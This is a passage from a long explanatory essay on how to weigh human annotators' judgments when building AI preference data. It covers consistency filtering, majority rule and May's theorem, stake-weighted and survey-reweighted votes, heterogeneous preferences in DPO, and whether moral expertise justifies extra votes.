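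The half of annotators with the higher ratios rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the other half. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65. Removing annotators with high ratios therefore raises the pool's average harm rating, even though the measure doesn't compare annotators with each other.

In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority verdict, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with the full pool, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% they report for filtering seems to be the sum of the two, 28 of 150. The 13.2 points are the gap between the halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the average rating by only about 6.6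 points. These are still large effects for a step meant to remove noise.

The similarity threshold can't have caused the correlation, because the ratio uses themes instead of similar pairs, but the scale could have contributed. Suppose three annotators perceive harm identically, but one adds 30 points to every rating and another subtracts 30, within the limits of 0 and 100. They rate three serious themes, each with prompts that the middle annotator scores at 50, 70 and 90, and one mild theme with scores of 10, 30 and 50. Many of the strict annotator's ratings in the serious themes are capped at 100, which lowers their variance. The average ratios are 0.54 for the strict annotator, 0.65 for the middle one and 0.71 for the lenient one, although none of them is inconsistent. If most themes were mild, the order would be reversed.

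More seriously, the ratio can count fine distinctions as inconsistency. Li, Mire and colleagues generated prompts on the same subject that range from harmless to clearly harmful. Suppose two annotators each rate five prompts about guns, from a question about the law to a request for help with smuggling, and five about office life. Both score the office prompts from 10 to 30 in steps of 5. The first considers anything about guns dangerous and gives those prompts 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100. The second judges each request separately and gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100.

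The first annotator has an average ratio of 0.04 and an average rating of 55, while the second has an average ratio of 0.58 and an average rating of 40. The second is 15 points more permissive and, by this measure, much less consistent, but neither would change any answers if asked again. We don't know how many PluriHarms annotators resemble these two. We could check whether the people who contradicted themselves on the equivalent prompts also gave lower ratings overall.

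### Empty answers or unsettled views

Even if the ratio does measure instability, it is unclear what the filter removes. It may remove answers that express no preference, in which case the stricter verdicts are closer to what people think. Or it may remove people whose views are real but unsettled, and leave the decision to those who have made up their minds.

Random answers alone are unlikely to explain a 13-point gap. Ratings spread evenly over the scale average 50. If the more consistent half averaged 70, for example, about two thirds of the other half's ratings would have to be random to bring its average down to 57. Attention checks should have caught most people who answered that way.

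Attention checks are items that anyone who reads them can get right. Li, Mire and colleagues included three that told participants to give a rating within a certain range, such as 40 to 60, and excluded the 8 of 108 people who failed any of them. With ranges of that width, someone who always answers at random passes all three about 1% of the time. The checks are weaker against occasional lapses, since someone who answers two thirds of the items at random passes about 11% of the time, and someone who answers half at random passes about 22% of the time. The 100 remaining participants rated clearly harmful prompts 92 on average and clearly harmless ones 7, so as a group they were paying attention.

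*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the second reading. The study asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the scenarios over several sessions. The 404 participants in the analysis had all passed attention checks. On average, they departed from their own usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. By the formula above, that is a consistency of roughly 89% to 68%.

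Choices were less stable when the scenario was harder for the participant, when the participant considered more of the patients' characteristics, and, to a modest extent, when they took longer to decide. A strict consistency filter would therefore tend to remove people who weigh more considerations. But it would also remove people who were tired or distracted, and Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone rarely show why someone changed their mind. They found that models' error rates in predicting choices were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. They didn't test whether removing the least stable participants would improve a model.

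The PluriHarms results are another reason not to remove annotators entirely. Stable differences between annotators accounted for only about 11% of the variance in the inconsistency ratio, while differences between themes accounted for about half. Demographics, political views and psychological traits predicted almost none of it. So a developer can't screen out inconsistent annotators by background, and someone whose ratings vary a lot on one theme may be consistent on another.

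### Better questions as an alternative to removal

If annotators contradict themselves mainly on greetings, the developer can drop the greetings instead of the annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest doing this or asking only whether replies to greetings are acceptable. They also suggest offering an "unsure" option, replacing broad criteria such as "helpful" with specific ones, and collecting separate ratings for each. An annotator could then mark the reply about Kanye West as balanced but evasive, instead of giving it an overall score that might change from day to day.

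Having annotators score texts a second time can also help. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored the subjectivity of some texts. The correlation between first and second scores was only 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other, so a strict filter might have removed both. But their second scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, far higher than in the first round. Some of this improvement may be due to chance, because the sample included texts on which the annotators had originally differed by more than 50 points, and extreme gaps tend to shrink when people try again. The annotators may also have come to understand the task better, in which case the developer should keep the second scores.

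Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency improves reward models. A fair test would compare filtering by consistency with removing the same number of annotators at random. It would also need to measure accuracy and strictness separately, since a reward model trained on the filtered data could penalize more responses without becoming more accurate.

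## What one person, one vote requires

Weighting annotators by accuracy and screening them by consistency both give some people more influence than others. A developer who regards preference data as votes needs a reason for any such difference, so "one person, one vote" is the natural default. Its requirements are less obvious when annotators judge different items, some groups are easier to recruit, or the data doesn't show who made which choice.

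### Anonymity and May's theorem

Social choice theory expresses the idea of equal votes through anonymity. A voting rule f takes the ballots b₁, …, bₙ of n voters and returns the winning option, or both options if they tie. As Grossi (2021) explains in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, f is anonymous if

f(b₁, …, bₙ) = f(b_π(1), …, b_π(n))

for every permutation π, which is a way of handing the same ballots to the voters in a different order. With two options, only the number of ballots for each can then affect the result. The voters' names may still be public.

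In the painkiller example, three annotators who were guessing chose A and two pharmacists chose B. If a pharmacist and a guesser swap ballots, the count is still three to two for A, so an anonymous rule gives the same result. Under log-odds weights, the swap turns a clear win for B into a tie, because the pharmacists' votes now cancel out.

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. A rule is neutral if the result switches whenever every voter switches options. It is positively responsive if an option that wins or ties always wins outright once another voter moves to it.

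Suppose an option could win or tie with two votes out of five. If another voter switched to it, it would have to win outright with three. But the other option would then have two votes, so by anonymity and neutrality it would also have to win or tie, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out a win with fewer votes.

Each of May's conditions excludes something a developer might want. A rule that declares a tie unless one option gets two thirds of the votes isn't positively responsive. A rule that picks the more cautious answer unless two thirds oppose it isn't neutral. An equally weighted majority vote meets all of the conditions. A competence-weighted one in which everyone has a positive weight meets all but anonymity, and it meets that too if the weights are too similar to change any result.

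May's theorem applies to a single decision and takes the ballots as given. It doesn't show that the majority chooses well, or that a developer should replace a three-to-two split with a majority label. Training a reward model on the split as a 60% preference weights the five annotators just as equally.

### Equal treatment across a whole record

Truth discovery can be anonymous in one sense and not in another. It is anonymous in that it applies the same formula to everyone and does not use their names. If Ana and Eli swap their complete records in the earlier table of six comparisons, the algorithm gives Eli the high score and Ana the low one, and reaches the same six verdicts.

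If they swap only their votes on comparison 6, the count is still three to two for A, but the algorithm's result changes from B to A. Ana's vote is now for A, and she matches the majority on all six comparisons. The weight of a person's vote on one item depends on how they voted on the others.

In *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery*, Singleton and Booth (2022) state the two kinds of equality as separate conditions. Symmetry, which combines anonymity and neutrality, means the results depend only on the pattern of votes, not on the names of the people, answers or questions. Per-object independence means the ranking of the answers to a question depends only on the votes on that question. They prove that any rule with both properties ranks the answers to each question by number of votes, provided that an extra vote always helps an answer. The result also holds when people skip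 questions, as annotators do.

Singleton and Booth consider per-object independence undesirable. In their example, four crowdworkers label two images. On the first, workers s and t give different labels and the other two don't vote. On the second, t agrees with the other two and s disagrees with all three. The Sums algorithm scores each worker by the total credibility of their answers and each answer by the total trustworthiness of its supporters, repeating until the scores settle. It gives s a trust score of 0 and t a score of 1, so t's label wins on the first image.

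Weighting annotators by competence is sensible if each image has a right label. It follows from the basic principle of truth discovery, which Singleton and Booth call Coherence, that trust in people and trust in their answers should rise together. They prove that no rule can satisfy both Coherence and their three other conditions, so they give up one of those conditions, independence. According to Li and colleagues, most truth discovery methods also assume that a source is equally likely to be right about everything.

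If the two questions were about tone, s would lose any say on the first because few people shared their taste on the second. Coherence isn't justified in that case, and an equal vote requires per-object independence. A developer could truthfully claim that its algorithm applies the same rule to everyone even though one type A annotator outvotes six of type B, as in the earlier group of ten.

A reward model can't satisfy per-object independence literally, because it uses each comparison to predict others. Dai and Fleisig point out that conditions borrowed from voting have to be reformulated to cover responses and people absent from the data. A developer can still adopt the narrower condition that a person's weight on a value question should not depend on how often their other choices match everyone else's.

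### Weights when people want different things

Log-odds weights depend on the assumption that there is one right answer. Without that assumption, a developer can look for the rule that gives people the largest total benefit. Suppose there are two options, and each person gains s, their stake, if the one that suits them better wins instead of the other. They vote for that option with probability p. Before the vote, either option is equally likely to suit them better, and other people's votes give no information about which one does.

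When this person votes for A, there is a probability p that A is better for them by s and a probability 1 − p that it is worse by s. The expected benefit to them of choosing A over B is therefore

p × s − (1 − p) × s = s(2p − 1)

The developer weights each vote by s(2p − 1), adding the weights for everyone who chose A and subtracting them for everyone who chose B. If the total is above zero, A has the higher expected benefit. If everyone has the same stake s and the same p above one half, this is a simple majority vote.

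The table compares these weights, for equal stakes, with log-odds weights. Both columns set the weight at p = 0.75 to 1.

| p | Relative weight, separate interests | Relative weight, one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 4.2 |

Log-odds weights rise without limit because a nearly infallible witness can settle a shared question for everyone. Someone who knows their own interests perfectly still adds only their own gain, so their weight can't exceed s. In the earlier pool, one annotator at 0.9 outvoted four at 0.6. With separate interests and equal stakes, they tie, because the one annotator has a weight of 0.8 and the four have a combined weight of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

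The formula gives the same proportions as Berend and Kontorovich's simple weights, but here p is how reliably people choose what serves their own interests. Their agreement with others doesn't measure this. In the group of ten, type B annotators picked their preferred tone 90% of the time, so on tone they deserve the same weight as type A, 0.8. If the developer used type B's agreement score of 0.58 as p, their weight would be 0.16. How consistently people answer repeated items is a better guide to p, although someone can be consistently wrong about what is good for them.

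The derivation is weaker when people want similar things, because other people's votes then provide evidence about what suits me. As our interests converge, the best rule moves towards log-odds weights.

### The case for weighting by stake

Suppose the three type B annotators represent people who find gentle warnings hard to follow in an emergency and each have a stake of 3. Tone matters little to the other seven, who each have a stake of 1. The gentle answer wins an equal vote by seven to three, but the blunt one produces a total benefit of 9 instead of 7. The minority's preference produces more benefit whenever its members' stakes are more than 7/3 times the majority's.

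Economists have derived similar weights for people who know their own interests but might misreport them. *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (Azrieli and Kim, 2014) studies choices between two options when nobody can pay anyone else. Of the rules that give people no reason to lie, a weighted majority vote produces the greatest total benefit when each person's weight equals what they can expect to gain if their preferred option wins. In a draft paper, Azrieli (2015) found that the benefit lost by giving everyone an equal vote grows as stakes become more unequal.

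Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. By stakes they mean effects on people's interests, so feeling strongly about a decision doesn't by itself give someone a stake in it. They think equal votes suit national elections because citizens' stakes are roughly equal there. By the same reasoning, towns decide local matters and individuals decide where to live, because outsiders have little or no stake.

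They also show that stake weights prevent some well-known failures of majority rule. Suppose three people get the following benefits from three responses:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 6 |

By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so there is no overall winner. C beats A only because two people who each gain 1 outvote one who loses 5. If each person's vote is weighted in proportion to how much better one response is for them than the other, B beats A by 6 to 5, B beats C by 9 to 5, and A beats C by 5 to 2. This ranks the responses B, A, C, which is also their order by total benefit. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that the two orders always match if people vote according to their interests. Their version also allows gains for the worst-off to count for more.

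These weights differ from one pair of options to the next. Person 3 has a stake of 4 in the choice between A and B but only 1 in the choice between A and C. A developer who followed the theorem would need a separate weight for each annotator on each comparison. Angell and Huseby also favour weighting by stake, but in *The All Affected Principle* they argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion faces serious objections and propose another.

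### Objections to anonymity and to stake weights

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) question whether anonymity is a meaningful requirement for AI, because an AI system may affect some people much more than others, and those people may deserve more consideration. They also observe that a system that ignores everyone trivially satisfies anonymity.

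May's other conditions address the second complaint. Neutrality rules out a system that always returns the same option, and positive responsiveness rules out one that always declares a tie. The complaint that decisions affect people unequally is more serious, but it is difficult to weight votes by people's stakes in the outcome.

People's stakes in a decision are hard to measure. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that measuring them requires a theory of what is good for people and how to compare one person's gains with another's. A developer would have to decide, for example, how much more or less a clearer warning matters to an anxious reader than to a calm one. Rough differences are sometimes obvious, as when blind users depend on a model's descriptions of images more than sighted users do.

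If annotators set their own weights, anyone who wants to win has a reason to claim the largest possible stake, and the weights soon carry no information. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that once the weights are fixed, a weighted vote is no easier to manipulate than an equal one. The developer could therefore set the weights in advance from outside evidence, but groups would then have a reason to lobby over that evidence. Bachmann and colleagues suggest setting the weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers.

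Equal votes also express equal standing. *equality of power and fair public decision making* says that many political theorists consider equal weight for each person's opinion the defining feature of democracy, and cites Robert Dahl's view that all human beings are of equal worth. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that it is disrespectful to let people with little at stake overrule those with a lot. This reply is persuasive when the difference in stakes is plain to everyone. When the difference is disputed, a developer that gives some people a lower weight tells them it thinks the outcome matters less to them than they say.

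Equal weights are the better default for ordinary questions of tone. The case for unequal weights is strongest where stakes differ greatly and outsiders can check the difference. A developer can also let people with small stakes abstain. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that a 40% minority with high stakes can win an equal vote if enough of the other 60% abstain. If the whole minority votes, it wins when fewer than two thirds of the majority do. A "no preference" option, which Anthropic's scale lacked, would let annotators abstain in the same way.

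### Equal weight within a population

Equal voting requires a list of voters, but equality alone doesn't determine who should be on it. A developer could give votes to a model's current users, the adults of one country, or everyone the model's answers affect, and each choice would give different results. Brighouse and Fleurbaey remark that their principle determines both who should vote and how much each vote counts, since it gives no vote to someone with no stake.

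Annotators are seldom the people with the most at stake. Someone who compares two warnings about an overdose, for example, usually isn't the person who has taken the tablets. It makes more sense to treat annotators as representatives of people with similar preferences, so Dai and Fleisig model them as a sample from a population instead of a fixed electorate. The aim is then to give each member of that population equal weight, which can require weighting the annotators unequally.

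Survey researchers correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving each respondent a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose 35% of a model's users are under 35, but the developer recruits 700 annotators under 35 and 300 who are older. The younger annotators get a weight of 0.35/0.70 = 0.5 and the older ones 0.65/0.30 = 2.17, so an older annotator's vote counts 4.3 times as much as a younger one's. Swapping a younger annotator's ballot with an older one's could change the result, so the rule isn't anonymous among annotators, but each age group has influence in proportion to its share of users.

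Reweighting makes the results less precise. These 1,000 annotators give about as much precision as 632 equally weighted ones, by the formula for effective sample size. Reweighting also can't supply the views of a group that has no annotators, and it assumes that the people recruited from each group resemble the rest of it. If most disagreement is within age groups, balancing the ages will change little.

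Annotators who make many comparisons can still dominate their groups. If the developer also divides each person's weight by their number of comparisons, the two corrections multiply. A comparison from a younger annotator who made 1,000 would have a weight of 0.5/1,000, while one from an older annotator who made 50 would have a weight of 2.17/50, which is 87 times as much. With a limit of 100 comparisons per person, the difference would be about 9 times. Recruitment targets for each group and limits on each person's workload are therefore better than large corrections afterwards.

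### What choices can't show without annotator identifiers

Even a perfectly representative pool leaves a problem if the data doesn't show which choices came from the same person. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider a population with several types of user, each with its own rewards. They want to train one model to maximise the average reward across users.

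Shirali and colleagues have a technical reason for using an average. Adding 10 to all of one type's rewards would leave its choices unchanged but could change which type appears worst off, so the aim of helping the worst-off type has no definite meaning in preference data. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average avoids this problem. They choose equal weights but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

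They then prove that, with at least two responses and two types of user, no method can reliably rank responses by average reward from anonymous comparisons. The following populations show why. Everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and each number is the amount by which one response's reward exceeds another's.

| Population | Preferences | Share of choices for A | Average lead of A |
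|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% prefer A by 1, 30% prefer B by 1 | 59% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 70% prefer A by 1.7, 30% prefer B by 6 | 59% | −0.6 |
| 3 | 45% prefer A by 6, 55% prefer B by 1.1 | 59% | 2.1 |

If each person makes one choice, a developer sees A win 59% of the time in all three populations, and more data of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart. But the average reward favours B in population 2, and most people prefer B in population 3.

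Averaging rewards also doesn't give annotators equal votes, because someone with a lead of 6 contributes six times as much to the average as someone with a lead of 1, as in weighting by stake. But the formula assigns a large lead to anyone who chooses consistently, so a careful annotator with mild preferences can look like someone with a lot at stake.

Standard training differs from both. Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, DPO ranks responses by how often a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative, known as the Borda count. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included. They estimated rewards from Pew opinion surveys and found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top choice for 136 of those. The data were survey answers rather than comparisons of AI responses, and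 the estimates rely on a model of how people choose.

Linking choices by the same person recovers some of the missing information. If annotators judged the same comparison twice, their two answers would match 61% of the time in population 1, 82% in population 2 and 79% in population 3. Population 1 is easy to distinguish from the others, but 2 and 3 look similar even though their averages favour different responses. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of choices by the same person to estimate how much rewards vary across users and to correct DPO, though the correction is only approximate. The developer can link choices without names by giving each annotator a random number.

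Longer records allow a developer to estimate rewards for each type of user and average them. Shirali and colleagues also tested a method that collects a judgment from every type on every comparison and learns only from the comparisons on which all types agree. They simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The resulting reward model matched the true average on 93.9% of test comparisons, compared with 89.6% for a model trained on unlinked choices. The method needed many more judgments, because the researchers kept sampling each comparison until all three types agreed.

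Giving people equal weight can even require weighting their choices unequally. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that a developer who can weight each person's choices separately on each comparison can reach any weighted average of their preferences, including the equally weighted one. In population 2, the 30% who prefer B would need about 59% of the weight on this comparison for the reward model to learn the average lead of −0.6. The developer would have to know everyone's rewards to calculate that figure, so the proof shows that such weights exist but doesn't provide a way to find them.

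Response times may compensate for missing annotator identifiers. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes that people decide faster when their preference is stronger, and proves that choices and response times together can reveal the average preference even if each person makes only one choice. The proof depends on a particular model of decision-making, and in preference data a slow answer may only mean that the annotator had long responses to read.

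## Whether expertise earns extra votes on questions of value

A developer can give annotators unequal weights to balance a sample or to reflect unequal stakes. Another possible reason is that some people are better judges of what matters. Suppose a user with advanced cancer asks whether to have another course of chemotherapy, and five annotators compare two responses. Both describe the treatment accurately, but response A recommends it because it would probably add a few months of life, and response B advises against it because those months would be hard. One of the annotators is a cancer doctor. She knows more than the other four about what the treatment does, but it isn't obvious that she is a better judge of whether length of life matters more than comfort.

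Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with epistocracy, a political system that gives more power to those judged more knowledgeable. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets out the argument for it in steps. Adapted to annotators, they are:

1. Some answers to value questions are better than others.
2. Some people know better than others which answers these are.
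3. Those people should therefore have more say.

### Better and worse answers to value questions

Many democrats reject the argument for extra votes because, as Lippert-Rasmussen reports, they hold that answers to political questions are a matter of personal preference. If so, value questions have no right answers, so nobody can be competent at answering them, and log-odds weights have no competence to measure.

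The view that no answer to a value question is better than any other doesn't establish that votes should be equal, because it also implies that equal votes are no better than a dictator's orders. Anyone who defends equal votes as fairer accepts that at least one value question has a better answer. A more modest view is that only some value questions do. Torturing babies for fun is wrong whatever anyone thinks, but there may be no fact about how gentle a warning should be. If there isn't, an equal vote on tone is a reasonable compromise between people who want different things.

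Moral realists believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's beliefs or preferences. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains that some other theories also allow for right answers. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard derives moral truths from commitments she thinks anyone must have to act at all, so these truths are the same for everyone. Other theories derive moral truths from each person's own commitments, so the truths can differ between people.

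The cancer patient's case fits the view that the right answer to a question of value can differ from person to person. The right balance between time and comfort may depend on what she still hopes to do and how much discomfort she is willing to bear. If so, there is a better answer for her, but it doesn't hold for all patients. A doctor who had known her for years might judge it well, but an annotator can't do so from her prompt alone, whatever their training.

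Equal votes can also make sense if there is one right answer for everyone. When a developer can't tell which annotators are more likely to be right, they all have the same expected competence, and the log-odds rule gives them the same weight. People may also be entitled to an equal say in a decision they could get wrong, just as adults are entitled to run their own lives even if someone else would do it better. So a developer can decide how to count votes without first settling whether there are moral facts, and it matters more whether anyone can identify the people who know them.

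### Singer's case for moral experts

In *Moral Experts* (1972), Peter Singer argued against the view, then common among philosophers, that their training gave them no special knowledge of what people ought to do. Gilbert Ryle had defended a version of this view, arguing that knowing right from wrong involves caring about the difference, which is why people can stop caring about it but can't forget it. He concluded that this wasn't really a case of knowing, and that an honest man was not an expert at anything.

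Singer replies that honesty and charity are fairly simple on their own but can conflict. If a rich customer overpays someone by mistake, that person could point out the error or donate the extra money to feed the hungry, and may not know which to choose even if they care a great deal about doing right.

Singer's positive argument uses the example of eating meat. To decide whether it is wrong, a person needs to know how much animals can suffer, how farms treat them, how a vegetarian diet affects human health, and whether the world would have more food without meat production. They must then combine these facts with their moral views and watch for bias from their own appetite. Someone who knows the concepts and arguments and has plenty of time should reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone who doesn't.

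This is a good argument that some people are better placed to answer moral questions, but a weaker one for giving their votes extra weight, because much of their advantage comes from information and time, which a developer can give any annotator. Familiarity with moral arguments is harder to pass on. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed in moral expertise, and most thought that philosophical training contributes to it, though they disagreed about what it consists of. They also have an obvious interest in the answer.

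### Moral judgment without an answer key

People are more willing to rely on experts about facts than about morality, which Sarah McGrath presented in 2011 as a puzzle for moral realists. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates the puzzle with two cases. Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert told him so, and nobody objects. John believes that eating meat is permissible, but only because Stephanie, whom he regards as a moral expert, told him so. John's reliance on Stephanie seems suspicious, although realists think that there are moral facts for her to report, just as there are geographical ones.

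McGrath limits the puzzle to pure moral deference. If John wants to give to the charity that saves the most lives per dollar and asks Stephanie which one does, he is relying on her for a fact. If he asks her to suggest a grade for a student who has annoyed him all semester, he is relying on her being less biased. Neither is suspicious, but something has gone wrong if John slaps a colleague and his only defence is that Stephanie said it was permissible.

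The cancer doctor's estimate of how many months the treatment adds is like the advice about charities. The other annotators have good reason to accept it. If they also relied solely on her judgment that the months are worth the discomfort, that would be pure moral deference.

McGrath also argues that we can't identify moral experts the way we identify experts on many other subjects. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but to check a moral expert's record, we have to work out the right answers to moral questions ourselves. If we can do that, we hardly need the expert. Disagreement among ethicists makes this worse, because even if one side is reliably right, an outsider can't tell which.

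Developers face the same difficulty when they write test questions. A reference book can supply the correct answer to a question about doses, but the answer key for a question about time and comfort would be somebody's moral opinion. Michael Cholbi argues that even the conditions for counting as a moral expert depend on a moral theory. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce, might fail an annotator for refusing to lie to a patient, while a follower of Kant might fail one for agreeing to lie. Agreement scores don't help either, because they would favor whichever moral outlook was most common in the pool, as they favored type A's taste in tone.

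Without a way to check answers to questions of value, people also have less chance to become experts in them. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, note that experts in other fields improve through accurate feedback, and that without it moral expertise is unlikely to reach a high standard. Some philosophers suggest that advisers could get feedback from what happens to people who follow their advice. A developer could ask cancer patients or their families whether they regretted their choice of treatment. That would expose some bad advice, such as advice to accept a treatment that nearly everyone later wished they had refused. But if one family is grateful for three more months and another remembers mainly the pain, someone still has to decide how much each answer counts.

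### How steady philosophers' judgments are

Researchers can test moral judgment without an answer key by changing something that shouldn't matter. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) changed the order in which people read moral dilemmas and compared professional philosophers with other academics and non-academics.

One pair of dilemmas came from the trolley problem. In Switch, a bystander saves five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, the bystander saves the five by pushing someone into the trolley's path. People who read Push first were more likely to rate the two acts the same. Among philosophers, 54% did so when Switch came first and 73% when Push came first. Among non-academics, the figures were 53% and 68%.

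*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports a second experiment, designed to give expertise a better chance to affect judgments. The researchers recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Drop, the bystander pulls a lever that drops someone through a trapdoor. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

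The participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A saves 200 of them for certain, while programme B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read descriptions of the same programmes that gave the number of people who would die.

| Judgment | First condition | Second condition |
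|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch rated the same (all participants) | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) |
| Drop and Switch rated the same (all participants) | 46% (Switch first) | 70% (Drop first) |
| Risky programme chosen by philosophers | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Risky programme chosen by others | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

Because each participant read a randomly assigned wording, the two groups of philosophers should have had similar views. The gap between 32% and 79% therefore suggests that the wording determined the choice of at least 47% of them. For the other participants, the figure is at least 40%, and the difference between 47% and 40% could easily be due to chance.

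Neither reflection nor specialist knowledge reduced these effects. Participants who had to reflect took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order of the cases influenced them just as much. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases the same rose from 26% to 56% when the Switch case came second. Among the other philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%. The larger shift among the specialists may be due to chance, since this comparison included only 99 of them.

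Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that choices were closer to an even split in the second disaster that each participant read about. This counts against one explanation of the disaster results, that some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would give them a good reason to prefer the certain option. If that were the explanation, the wording should have mattered just as much in the second disaster. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results but still suspected that sufficiently expert people would resist such effects.

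Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five other scenarios on moral philosophers and laypeople. Across all five, the framing of a case influenced both groups, and the difference between them was not significant. One scenario asked whether a man should divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while the philosophers showed no significant effect. Horvath and Wiegmann call this a genuine advantage, but it is weak evidence for one, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups barely differ.

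In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Antti Kauppinen argues that ethicists' skill lies in considering cases in context and alongside other cases, so quick verdicts on isolated stories don't test it. This may defend moral philosophy, but it doesn't support giving ethicists extra weight as annotators, because annotators make just such quick verdicts when they compare responses. Ethicists may contribute more by writing arguments for other annotators to read. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence.

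A developer can reduce order effects more easily by showing responses in random order. This keeps the order from pushing the whole pool of annotators in the same direction, though it doesn't make any one annotator more consistent.

### Mill's extra votes for the educated

John Stuart Mill thought that if some people had better moral judgment and we could identify them, this would justify giving them more votes. He proposed giving every citizen at least one vote and the better educated several. David Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), argues against the proposal but thinks it is probably the strongest case for epistocracy.

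Mill's plural voting scheme survives an objection that Aristotle made to rule by a wise few. Even if one person is wiser than everyone else, a group that includes that person may make better decisions than that person alone. Estlund compares this to a school test on which the best student would do worse alone than together with the next few. Mill can accept the point because his scheme lets everybody vote. The value of many perspectives is a reason to include people, but it doesn't show that their votes should be equal.

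Mill proposed extra votes for the educated rather than the wise, which avoids arguments about who is wise. He wanted to stop the largest class, which was also less educated, from passing laws in its own interest without having to persuade anyone else. He also wanted political institutions to recognise that some opinions are worth more than others. But he insisted that people with fewer votes should be able to understand the reason for the difference and see that it was just.

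### Why knowing better may not be enough

Estlund accepts that some people may know more about what should be done, but he denies that this alone entitles them to more power. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on the website Cato Unbound (2006), he calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". Caplan might be sure that economists know best, but other reasonable citizens could doubt it, and they would have to live under the economists' decisions.

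This rests on a requirement that political authority be justifiable to everyone it governs, setting aside unreasonable objections. It would be unreasonable for me to reject an arrangement merely because it doesn't make me king. But an objection can be reasonable even if it is mistaken. In Estlund's example, even if the pope knew best how to run a country, a citizen who doubted it would be neither crazy nor vicious, so the pope's wisdom couldn't justify his rule to that citizen.

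Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. People may have reason to obey an expert if doing so helps them act better than they would on their own judgment. But he argues that in a society with many different values, people would usually have reason to follow different experts or none, so no expert would have authority over them all.

An education requirement is harder to reject on these grounds. Estlund grants that no reasonable person could deny that a well-educated population tends to rule itself more wisely. He argues that educated people could still be worse judges as a group, because they may differ from everyone else in other ways.

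Suppose education raises a person's probability of judging rightly from 0.60 to 0.70, and a certain prejudice lowers it by 0.25. If 60% of educated people have the prejudice and 10% of everyone else does, the averages are

educated: 0.70 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55

others: 0.60 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.575

The educated would have averaged 0.45 without their education, so it has made them more reliable. But they are still the less reliable group, and extra votes would give them more influence.

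Mill's defenders could try to remedy this by giving the extra votes to a subset of the educated that matches the population by race, class and gender, and also by religion and sexual orientation if someone complained about those. But they couldn't easily match it for racism, which people hide, or correct for a bias that nobody has thought of. Estlund thinks it is reasonable to worry about both, given the history of schemes that privileged some citizens over others. His main example is the literacy tests that once kept many poor Black citizens in the American South from voting.

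Landa and Pevnick (2019) call these the disagreement objection and the demographic objection. They say the standard view in democratic theory is that the two objections make epistocracy unjustifiable.

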